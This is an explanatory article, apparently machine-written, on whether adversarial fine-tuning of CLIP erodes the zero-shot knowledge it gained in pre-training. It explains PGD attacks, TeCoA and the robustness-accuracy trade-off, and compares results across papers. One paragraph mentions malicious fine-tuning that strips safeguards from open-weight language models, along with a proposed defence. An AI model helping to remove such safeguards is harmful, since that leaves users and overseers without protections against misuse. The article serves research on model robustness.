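# Does adversarial fine-tuning erode what foundation models learned in pre-training?

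## What is adversarial fine-tuning, and what knowledge could it erode?

Adversarial fine-tuning is a method of making a large neural network harder to fool. Engineers take a model that has finished its main training and train it further on inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes. The model usually becomes more resistant to such inputs, but it often becomes worse at tasks it used to handle well.

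Developers train a foundation model once, at great expense, on a very broad collection of data, and then use it for many tasks. This main training is called pre-training. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller and usually narrower collection. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which is a score of how wrong the output is. Fine-tuning does not protect what the model learned in pre-training unless developers add a term to the loss for that purpose. Researchers call it forgetting when later training destroys an ability that earlier training produced.

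### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Most of the direct evidence on this question comes from a single model, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder, f, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder, g, turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI pre-trained CLIP to predict which caption goes with which image, using 400 million pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

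The training works in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption, using the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

cos(f(x), g(t)) = f(x)·g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

This gives an N-by-N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. The contrastive loss is low when each diagonal entry is well above the other entries in its row and column. Training therefore pulls matching pictures and captions together and pushes the rest apart, without using a list of categories.

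That last fact is what makes CLIP so flexible. To sort pictures into K classes, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), embeds the captions, and picks whichever has the highest cosine with the picture. The procedure is zero-shot: the model receives no training examples for the task. To get probabilities rather than just a winner, the code multiplies each cosine by 100 and normalises:

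p(k given x) = exp(100·cos(f(x), g(tₖ))) / Σⱼ exp(100·cos(f(x), g(tⱼ)))

The usage example in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository compares one picture with three captions and outputs probabilities of 0.993 for "a diagram", 0.004 for "a dog" and 0.003 for "a cat". The natural logarithm of 0.9928/0.0042 is about 5.5, so the cosine for "a diagram" exceeded the cosine for "a dog" by only about 0.055. The gap to "a cat" was about 0.058. Because such a small difference in angle produces near-certainty, it is less surprising that a small change to a picture can change the answer.

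### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For images, researchers usually limit how much the attacker may change any pixel value, and they call this limit the perturbation budget, ε. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by one level, which no human viewer would notice. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tested the unmodified CLIP model on 16 datasets and found that alterations within this budget cut its average accuracy from 61.5% to 2.7%.

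The attacker in such tests normally has full access to the model's weights and uses projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, this tells the attacker whether raising it would make the model more wrong or less.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
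4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it (the "projection"), then return to step 2 for as many rounds as planned.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and y for the correct label:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

If a pixel has a value of 120 and ε and α are both 1/255, the first step raises it to 121. If the gradient still points upwards, the second step raises it to 122, and the projection brings it back to 121. Xing, Zhao and Sebe used these settings during fine-tuning, with two steps per image. They used ten steps for testing. With CLIP, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct caption, so the attack in effect turns the image embedding away from that caption and towards a wrong one.

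PGD is a strong attack, but somewhat less reliable than it first appeared. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later identified two ways in which PGD can fail and make a defence look stronger than it is. First, a fixed step size may suit one model and not another. Second, when a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even though a successful alteration may be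 close by.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, has become a standard stronger test. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The result was lower than the published one in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

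Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack could only lower it, and a figure from ten-step PGD is not comparable with one from AutoAttack. Clean accuracy does not depend on an attack. The evidence of forgetting is mostly clean accuracy, so it holds even where the measured gains in robustness turn out to be inflated.

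### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over (x, y) in D, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ to each image x in the dataset D that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part is ordinary training, which chooses weights θ that keep the loss low on the changed images. In practice, the program runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, updates the weights on the resulting images, and then attacks again, because the old adversarial images were made for the old weights. Mądry and colleagues trained small image classifiers this way from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests. They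 also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images alone.

The formula stays the same when training starts from a pre-trained model, but this model, unlike a network with random weights, has knowledge to lose. CLIP's weights encode what the model learned from 400 million captioned images, and the outer minimisation can overwrite any of that knowledge that does not help with D.

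D is now a much smaller dataset. Nobody outside OpenAI has CLIP's original data, so researchers substitute a proxy, most often ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) or its cut-down version TinyImageNet (200 classes). *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) introduced a method called TeCoA and the procedure that later work followed, in which a model is fine-tuned on one dataset and then tested for robustness on many others without further training. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) needed only two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training and showed the model roughly one five-thousandth as many images. Even this little fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour on every task, because all tasks use the same weights.

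The training signal also changes. Pre-training pairs each picture with its own caption, whereas most adversarial fine-tuning trains the model to predict the correct class. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that this draws many different pictures of dogs towards the single text "a photo of a dog". They add that changing CLIP's weights harms its generality even when the images are clean, so some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the adversarial images. Finally, adversarial fine-tuning usually updates only one of CLIP's two encoders. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, train the image encoder and freeze the text encoder, so the model's representations of pictures change while its representations of captions stay the same.

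Some work on language models uses "adversarial fine-tuning" to describe an attacker further training an openly released model to strip out its safeguards. "Malicious fine-tuning" is the clearer name for that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examines it on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and distinguishes training that stops the model refusing requests from training that builds up its skill in a dangerous field. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a form of adversarial training as a defence, in which the simulated attacks change the model's weights rather than its inputs. In adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, by contrast, the attack alters the input and the defender does the fine-tuning.

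### How to measure pre-trained knowledge

"Knowledge" is a loose word for what sits in a network's weights, and nobody can list the contents directly. Researchers measure what the model can do on tasks that the fine-tuning data did not cover. For CLIP this means zero-shot accuracy on a spread of unrelated datasets, before and after. Xing, Zhao and Sebe used 16, from everyday objects to pet breeds, car models, textures and tissue slides. Some of the unmodified model's clean scores, from their results, look like this:

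| Dataset | Task | Accuracy from guessing | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 37 breeds of cat and dog | 3% | 87.4% |
| Food101 | 101 dishes | 1% | 83.9% |
| EuroSAT | 10 kinds of land use, from satellite images | 10% | 42.6% |
| FGVCAircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 1% | 20.1% |
| Country211 | the country where someone took the photo | 0.5% | 15.3% |
| PCAM | tumour or no tumour in a tissue sample | 50% | 52.0% |

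An average over 16 datasets gives equal weight to datasets where CLIP has very different amounts of knowledge to lose, which matters when the average falls. CLIP's 15% on Country211 is about thirty times better than guessing, so it has knowledge to lose there. Its 52% on PCAM is barely better than guessing, so forgetting could not show up in that score.

Averages from different papers are also not directly comparable. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, also tested on 16 datasets, but with two variants of ImageNet in place of Country211 and PCAM, and their unmodified CLIP averages 65.6%, not 61.5%. Baselines differ even on the same dataset, with 58.6% against 52.0% for car models. Differences in model version, caption wording and image preparation can all cause such gaps, so it is safer to compare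 a fine-tuned model with the unmodified one in the same paper. Cui and colleagues also include ImageNet in their average after fine-tuning on it. Accuracy on ImageNet is then no longer zero-shot, and a gain there can hide losses on other datasets.

For language models, the counterpart is a set of written tests, run before and after fine-tuning. MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, is commonly used to test knowledge, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics problems, is commonly used to test reasoning. However, a model can lose marks on questions it could still answer correctly if fine-tuning has made it more likely to refuse or to answer in a different format.

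The same caution applies to CLIP. Its zero-shot score depends on the image embeddings and on how they line up with the caption embeddings. Suppose fine-tuning only rotated every image embedding in the same way. The distances between the image embeddings would stay the same, and so would the information that distinguishes a beagle from a pug. But the image embeddings would no longer line up with the frozen caption embeddings, and zero-shot accuracy could fall to the level of guessing. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the rotated embeddings with labelled examples, would score as well as before.

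Real fine-tuning is unlikely to be so simple. Still, even in the original model, the embeddings contain much information that matching them to captions does not recover. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports zero-shot scores mostly 10 to 25 points below those of a linear probe on the same features. Scores can also change when the weights do not. When Xing, Zhao and Sebe added faint random noise to EuroSAT's satellite images, CLIP's accuracy on them rose from 42.6% to 53.2%, though the noise cannot have taught the model anything about land use. A ten-point fall after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that the model has become less useful as it stands. Testing whether the information has left the weights requires a different kind of experiment, such as fitting a new probe or trying to restore the old behaviour with a little retraining.

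## What is the argument for using adversarial fine-tuning sparingly?

Xing, Zhao and Sebe made the argument in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. Their main proposal was a rival defence called the test-time counterattack, which alters a suspicious image before CLIP classifies it and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. They also tried the counterattack on copies of CLIP that had already gone through adversarial fine-tuning, and it helped those copies less than it helped the original. They concluded that the fine-tuning had made the image encoder less expressive. They wrote that adversarial fine-tuning "should be employed sparingly" on large pre-trained models because these models have learned so much about the real world.

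They close with a milder recommendation, which is to be cautious about adversarial fine-tuning "as the only approach" to making such models robust. A developer who fine-tunes heavily and then adds a second defence would be following this advice but not the stronger version. Neither version rules out adversarial fine-tuning, and both cover large pre-trained models in general, although all the paper's experiments are on CLIP.

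### The argument in steps

Xing, Zhao and Sebe make the argument in a few sentences scattered through the paper. Put in order, it runs:

1. Pre-training gives a foundation model broad knowledge that the fine-tuning data does not contain and cannot restore.
2. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model's weights using narrow data.
3. This change costs the model some of its general ability.
4. Other defences exist.
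5. Therefore, developers should not rely on adversarial fine-tuning alone.

The argument rests on a difference between foundation models and the small classifiers that researchers mostly trained from random weights in older work. A CIFAR-10 classifier learns only from CIFAR-10, and its users only apply it to the same ten classes. Adversarial training may make it less accurate on those classes, but it has almost no other abilities to lose. CLIP has much broader abilities from pre-training. When a developer fine-tunes it on TinyImageNet's 200 classes, the loss does not rise if the model gets worse at classifying satellite images or aircraft, so nothing in the training corrects the damage.

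Some evidence from ordinary fine-tuning supports the idea that a more broadly trained model can lose more. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) compares two models with the same architecture. One is a CLIP model pre-trained on LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and the other was pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K. They started with similar accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, but the LAION model forgot more after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. However, the ImageNet-21K model was also trained with different data augmentation and regularisation, so the breadth of the data may not fully explain the result.

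### What would confirm or refute each step

CLIP knows things that TinyImageNet could not teach it, since it recognises many dishes and car models for which TinyImageNet has no label. Knowledge lost in fine-tuning may be recoverable, because the developer still has the original weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, restored some of the knowledge that versions of CLIP had lost in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained these versions further to find weights connected by a straight line to both the original and the fine-tuned weights, without the loss function rising much along either line. But the method adjusts whichever parts the earlier fine-tuning had trained, and in their examples these are small additions such as learned prompts and linear output layers. Repairing a whole image encoder after adversarial fine-tuning would be harder, and success would considerably weaken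 the argument for using it sparingly.

Adversarial fine-tuning changes a model's weights by definition, so the open questions are how far the weights move and whether the training data has to be narrow. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced the method PMG-AFT, tracked how far CLIP's weights moved from their original values during training on TinyImageNet. They moved further with adversarial images than with clean ones. Distance is weak evidence of harm, though, because a model can behave the same after a large change to its weights and much worse after a small one. Most researchers in 2025 were using narrow data, but the method doesn't require it. A developer could attack and train on images as varied as those CLIP first learned from.

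A fall in clean accuracy on unrelated datasets would confirm that fine-tuning had reduced the model's general ability. We can attribute the loss to the adversarial images only if the fall is larger than after fine-tuning on clean versions of the same images. Xing, Zhao and Sebe made this comparison and found that clean accuracy fell much further with adversarial images. If the two falls had been equal, the cause would have been the narrow data, which would have been a reason to use any kind of fine-tuning sparingly.

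Other defences are only useful if they work against an attacker who knows about them. The 2025 paper is weakest on this point, because its main experiments assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights but does not know about the counterattack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated defences of this type before, and they give a formula for an adaptive attack on their own defence, but they report no results for it. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that several earlier test-time defences lose accuracy sharply as the attack budget grows, and that adversarially fine-tuned models also degrade beyond the budget they were trained for. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) continues the work on test-time defences. Even an imperfect defence might justify the milder conclusion, if adding it allowed developers to fine-tune less.

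The stronger conclusion, that adversarial fine-tuning should be used sparingly, also assumes that the lost ability is worth more than the robustness gained. The paper doesn't state this assumption, and whether it holds depends on how the model is used. A company that only needs CLIP to sort photographs of damaged parcels can test it on parcels, and may not care that it has become worse at naming flowers. A company that offers CLIP to others as a general-purpose model cannot know which losses will matter to them.

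### Overfitting, forgetting and lost sensitivity

Xing, Zhao and Sebe make three complaints about adversarially fine-tuned models: the models overfit to the proxy dataset, they lose ability on other datasets, and their encoders become less sensitive to small changes in an image. Later discussions often treat these as a single complaint, though each can be true without the others.

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind. Xing, Zhao and Sebe use the word more loosely. Their evidence is that the fine-tuned models beat the original CLIP on clean images from TinyImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. Training on a dataset normally improves performance on it, so "specialisation" would be a better word, and it does no harm unless the model gets worse at something else. The improvement also doesn't always appear.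 When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet with TeCoA, its clean accuracy on that dataset fell from 56.0% to 48.8%, whereas the same method raised it in Xing, Zhao and Sebe's experiments.

Forgetting, by contrast, is defined by comparison with the model before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues show that a model can get worse at other tasks without improving on the proxy, and a model could also improve on the proxy without getting worse at anything else. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training breaks the alignment between images and captions. That would count as forgetting even if the encoder still held the information, because CLIP could no longer do the task.

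Sensitivity is about how far an embedding moves when the image changes slightly, and measuring it requires no labels. Xing, Zhao and Sebe add faint random noise n to an image x and compute

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

A τ of 0.2 means the noise shifted the embedding by a fifth of its length. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced this sensitivity by orders of magnitude on clean images, and fine-tuning on clean images also reduced it somewhat.

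We can't tell from a low τ alone whether fine-tuning has damaged an encoder. Xing, Zhao and Sebe believe that lower sensitivity is the main way these models become robust, which makes sense, because an attacker can do little with tiny changes that barely move the embedding. An encoder that ignored only noise too faint for anyone to see could still recognise every breed of dog, but one that responds less to all fine detail may miss the details that separate one aircraft variant from another. τ could be low in both cases. A model can also forget with no change in τ. For example, the uniform rotation of embeddings described earlier would leave τ the same and could still ruin zero-shot accuracy.

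The counterattack's disappointing results on fine-tuned models do not settle whether those models forgot what they learned in pre-training, either. The counterattack works by pushing an image's embedding away from where the attacker put it, so it is less effective on any encoder whose embeddings are hard to move, whether or not that encoder has forgotten anything. The fine-tuned models also already resisted many attacks, so the counterattack had fewer errors to correct. The fall in clean accuracy on unrelated datasets is much better evidence of forgetting.

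### How the position developed

Researchers had made a similar argument about language models in 2021. For CLIP, Wang and colleagues raised the main worry in January 2024, fourteen months before Xing, Zhao and Sebe. They reasoned that adversarial images are far from the ordinary images CLIP learned from, so a model has to change more to classify them correctly. They called the result overfitting and said it makes the model lose the ability to generalise that it gained in pre-training, which treats overfitting and forgetting as a single process. They responded by changing the training so that the fine-tuned model's outputs stay close to the original model's, and did not conclude that developers should use adversarial fine-tuning less.

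*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (April 2026), by the 2025 paper's three authors and three new colleagues, repeats that CLIP holds a great deal of real-world knowledge and that existing methods damage it. But Xing and colleagues now attribute much of the damage to the choice of data and training objective, and they describe adversarial fine-tuning as "still the most straightforward and effective method" for making models like CLIP robust. Their new version, AdvFLYP, attacks images from a million image-text pairs collected from the web and trains CLIP to match them with their own captions. They describe this as, in effect, resuming CLIP's pre-training with adversarial images and a frozen text encoder.

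The 2025 paper called for the field to look for alternatives to adversarial fine-tuning, while the 2026 paper aims to set a new standard for it. This is a large change of emphasis but not a retraction, because one can recommend using a method sparingly and still try to improve it.

A small experiment in the appendix of the 2026 paper supports the new emphasis. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP without any attacks, once on 100,000 web pairs and once on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images. The ImageNet version became slightly worse on average across 14 other datasets, while the web version did not. This sits awkwardly with the paper's own claim that changing the weights does harm even with clean images. By their own results, it depends on the images and on what the training asks the model to do with them. (The experiment changed both, so it cannot say which mattered more.)

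Even with broad data, however, AdvFLYP loses several points of clean accuracy compared with the original CLIP. The second step of the 2025 argument, about narrow data, no longer holds for every version of the method, but the third, about the loss of general ability, still does. Other researchers are also working on improvements. In October 2026, Cui and colleagues compared their own method with seven others, including AdvFLYP.

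### The price of robustness

Part of the fall in clean accuracy may be a trade-off for robustness that would occur even in a model with no pre-training, which is a serious objection to reading the fall as forgetting.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that making a classifier robust can require giving up some accuracy. In their example, a classifier predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained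 to maximize accuracy will therefore rely on this average.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but it moves the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, so they now point to the wrong label. An attacked example with a correct strong feature then looks just like an ordinary example of the other class with a wrong strong feature. A very accurate classifier gets nearly all of those ordinary examples right, so it must get nearly all of the attacked ones wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the strong feature is right with probability p, then

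robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

When the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Switching from the first classifier to the second lowers clean accuracy by four points, however much data is available. This drop isn't caused by forgetting, since neither classifier was pre-trained.

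Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image classifiers that they trained from scratch. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, but reduced it when there were many. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split a model's error under attack into two parts. The first comes from inputs the model gets wrong even without an attack. The second comes from inputs it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Training that reduces the second part can increase the first.

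The theorem shows that robustness can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that this happens with photographs. A person loses no accuracy by ignoring a change of 1/255 per pixel, and an ideal classifier might not either. But CLIP may get some of its accuracy from faint patterns that people do not use, and a robust version would have to stop using them.

The remedy for lost accuracy depends on its cause. Broader data or a closer tie to the original model could prevent forgetting, but neither would remove an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Existing results suggest that both forgetting and this trade-off contribute. On TinyImageNet itself, the TeCoA model of Xing, Zhao and Sebe scored 70.9% on clean images, against 77.1% for a model fine-tuned on the same dataset without attacks. Both had just trained on those classes, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the gap.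 The trade-off is a more likely one, but adversarial training may also have kept the model from learning the task fully. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports, from experiments with six pre-trained models and five datasets, that an adversarial objective can stop a model from learning its new task properly early in training, and that strengthening the attack gradually prevents this.

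However, the whole loss cannot be an unavoidable result of making a model robust. In the 2026 experiments, the regularised version of AdvFLYP had higher average clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA against attacks of the same strength. If TeCoA's robustness had required its entire loss, no method could have beaten it on both measures.

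## How much does CLIP lose, and is adversarial training or narrow data to blame?

Most measurements of the damage come from TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* introduced this method in 2022, and most later adversarial fine-tuning methods for CLIP build on it. CLIP lost about a third of its average zero-shot accuracy when fine-tuned with TeCoA on a small proxy dataset, and about a sixth on a much larger one. Fine-tuning without attacks did far less harm on either dataset, but attacks do more damage when the data is narrow.

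### How TeCoA works

TeCoA applies the two nested problems of adversarial training to CLIP's caption matching. Before training starts, the program writes one caption for each class in the proxy dataset and passes the captions through the frozen text encoder. This gives K fixed embeddings, g(t₁) to g(tₖ). For each batch, PGD then alters the images, and the program updates the image encoder f so that the altered images match their correct captions. The loss for an altered image x + δ of class y is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption:

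L(θ, x + δ, y) = −ln [ exp(100·cos(f(x + δ), g(t_y))) / Σⱼ exp(100·cos(f(x + δ), g(tⱼ))) ]

Suppose there are only two classes, and a picture of a goldfish has a cosine of 0.25 with "a photo of a goldfish" and 0.20 with "a photo of a bullfrog". The probability of the right caption is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. If an attack shifts the cosines to 0.22 and 0.24, the probability drops to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.1. The next update turns the embedding of the altered picture back towards the goldfish caption and away from the bullfrog one. The loss has no term for the unaltered picture or for the embedding that the original CLIP gave it.

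TeCoA's "contrastive" training compares each image with a fixed list of class captions, whereas CLIP's pre-training compared it with the other captions in the batch. The text still matters a good deal. The 2022 paper also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns an addition to the model's input and leaves the original weights unchanged. Prompt tuning worked better than fine-tuning the weights only when training did not use text. With text guidance, average robust accuracy over ImageNet and 15 other datasets rose by more than 31 points.

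Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, write down the problem that TeCoA is meant to solve. The attacker knows which task the model is doing and what the right answers are. The defender has to choose the weights without knowing the task, so the ideal weights would solve

min over θ of the average, over tasks T, of the average, over (x, y) in T, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

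TeCoA replaces the average over tasks with one task, the proxy dataset.

The captions are narrow too. Zhang and colleagues altered pictures from six of ImageNet's animal classes to reduce their match with the standard caption, "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Every alteration reduced that match, but only 64.8% reduced the match with fuller descriptions written by a language model, and only 28.6% did so when the comparison also used patches of the picture. Some altered pictures matched the fuller descriptions better than the originals had. TeCoA therefore trains the model partly to resist attacks against one particular phrase.

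### The loss after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet

Xing, Zhao and Sebe fine-tuned one copy of CLIP on TinyImageNet with TeCoA, using a perturbation budget of 1/255, and another copy on the same dataset without attacks. Average clean accuracy on 16 other datasets was 61.51% for the original model and 40.25% after TeCoA. Average robust accuracy, against ten-step PGD with the same budget, rose from 2.70% to 26.54%. These are some of their clean scores:

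| Dataset | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned without attacks | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (used for fine-tuning) | 57.6% | 77.1% | 70.9% |
| STL10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) | 96.4% | 94.5% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 84.9% | 64.6% |
| OxfordPets | 87.4% | 84.1% | 62.1% |
| Flowers102 | 65.5% | 53.4% | 36.8% |
| StanfordCars | 52.0% | 42.1% | 20.9% |
| Food101 | 83.9% | 64.9% | 30.0% |
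| EuroSAT | 42.6% | 27.6% | 16.6% |
| FGVCAircraft | 20.1% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| Average of the 16 other datasets | 61.5% | 55.8% | 40.3% |

Clean accuracy fell on all 16 datasets, but by very different amounts. It dropped from 83.88% to 29.98% on Food101 and only from 96.40% to 87.40% on STL10. Percentage points can understate the loss where CLIP's accuracy was already low. FGVCAircraft lost 15 points, compared with 54 for Food101, but those 15 points were almost three quarters of CLIP's original accuracy on that dataset.

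The same disturbance to CLIP's encoder would cause a small drop in accuracy on STL10 and a large one on Food101. STL10 has ten very different classes, so an embedding can move a long way before the nearest caption changes. Food101 has 101 dishes, many of which look alike, so a much smaller shift is enough to change the prediction from one dish to another. The difference between the two drops therefore doesn't show that CLIP's knowledge of animals and vehicles is better protected than its knowledge of food.

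Accuracy on TinyImageNet, the fine-tuning data, rose from 57.64% to 70.86%, but clean accuracy fell even on the full ImageNet, from 59.69% to 34.89%. TinyImageNet covers only a fifth of ImageNet's classes, and its images are only 64 pixels wide, so they look blurred when enlarged for CLIP. Fine-tuning on them does little to preserve the encoder's use of fine detail, which is needed to tell two kinds of flower or aircraft apart.

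Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On average, TeCoA loses 21.3 points on unaltered images and gains 23.8 on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it is therefore better overall only when attackers have altered more than about 47% of the images. Few applications face attacks that often. However, an attacker chooses which mistakes to cause, and those may do far more harm than accidental ones.

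The figures also slightly overstate the gain in robustness. On PCAM, a tissue dataset with two possible answers, TeCoA raises robust accuracy from 0.08% to 48.24%. But a model that gave the same answer for every slide would score about 50% under any attack, and TeCoA's clean accuracy on PCAM is 49.96%. PCAM accounts for 3 of the 23.8 points gained. Stronger attacks also lower robust accuracy, though the papers disagree about how much. When Wang and colleagues tested their own TeCoA model with AutoAttack instead of ten-step PGD, its average robust accuracy fell from 26.96% to 10.33%. In the 2026 paper by Xing and colleagues, a TeCoA model fine-tuned on ImageNet fell from 33.77% to 32.17%.

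Fine-tuning against larger perturbations lowers clean accuracy further, but most of the loss already occurs at ε = 1/255, where the perturbations are invisible. When Xing, Zhao and Sebe repeated the fine-tuning with ε = 4/255, average clean accuracy was 35.57%, with Food101 down to 21.90%. The average fell by 21.3 points at 1/255 and by only another 4.7 at 4/255, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT didn't fall any further. Robust accuracy against attacks of size 4/255 was 10.03%, compared with 6.51% for the model trained at 1/255.

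### The same images without attacks

The copy that Xing, Zhao and Sebe fine-tuned without attacks averaged 55.80%. Ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet lowered the average by 5.7 points, and adding the attacks lowered it by another 15.6, or 73% of the total drop. Since both copies saw the same dataset, this is the simplest evidence that the adversarial objective causes most of the drop.

The share of the loss that comes from ordinary fine-tuning varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning did almost no harm, and on CIFAR-100 it helped slightly, so the attacks account for the whole loss. On Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft, it already produced about two fifths of the loss, and on EuroSAT more than half. This is roughly what we would expect if narrow data mainly harms abilities it doesn't exercise, because CIFAR's tiny pictures of everyday things look quite similar to TinyImageNet's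 photographs, while EuroSAT's satellite images look nothing like them.

Wang and colleagues had made the same comparison a year earlier and got a different split. Their averages over 16 datasets, one of them TinyImageNet itself, were 59.98% for the original CLIP, 54.76% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.99% after TeCoA. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 40% of the total loss. The loss from ordinary fine-tuning was similar in the two papers, at 5.2 points for Wang and colleagues and 5.7 for Xing, Zhao and Sebe, but the further loss from adding attacks was 7.8 points in the first and 15.6 in the second.

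The strength of the attacks may explain part of this. Ten-step PGD at 1/255 left the unmodified CLIP with 17.38% robust accuracy in the earlier paper and only 2.70% in the later one, so the later paper's attack was evidently more effective, even though the budget was the same. If the attacks used in training differed in the same way, resisting them could have required larger changes to the later model. Image preparation may also have contributed. Xing, Zhao and Sebe found that it had a large effect on how fine-tuned models scored on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, and they used CLIP's recommended procedure throughout.

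The subtraction measures the extra damage from attacks only when the data is TinyImageNet, so we can't use it to tell whether attacks would do the same damage with broader data. It also doesn't separate the extra loss caused by forgetting from the loss that robustness inherently requires.

The design also lacks a model fine-tuned on images with random changes of the same size as the attacks. Attacked images differ from clean ones because their pixels are altered and because the alterations are chosen to fool the current model. The extra model would separate the effects of these two differences. Since random changes of 1/255 hardly affect CLIP's answers, it would probably end up close to the model fine-tuned on clean images, but this is a guess.

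### Broader data

In the AdvFLYP paper by Xing and colleagues, fine-tuning CLIP without attacks on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web left its average clean accuracy on 14 datasets almost unchanged, at 62.14% compared with 62.03% for the original model. Fine-tuning without attacks on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images, a narrower dataset, lowered it to 60.46%.

With ImageNet, the average loss was small, but losses on some datasets were larger. Accuracy fell from 83.83% to 77.99% on Food101 and from 52.13% to 46.61% on StanfordCars, while it rose a little on scenes. With web data, accuracy on both Food101 and StanfordCars stayed within a percentage point of where it started. Accuracy on EuroSAT still fell from 38.32% to 34.58%, but its satellite images are presumably rare among captioned pictures on the web.

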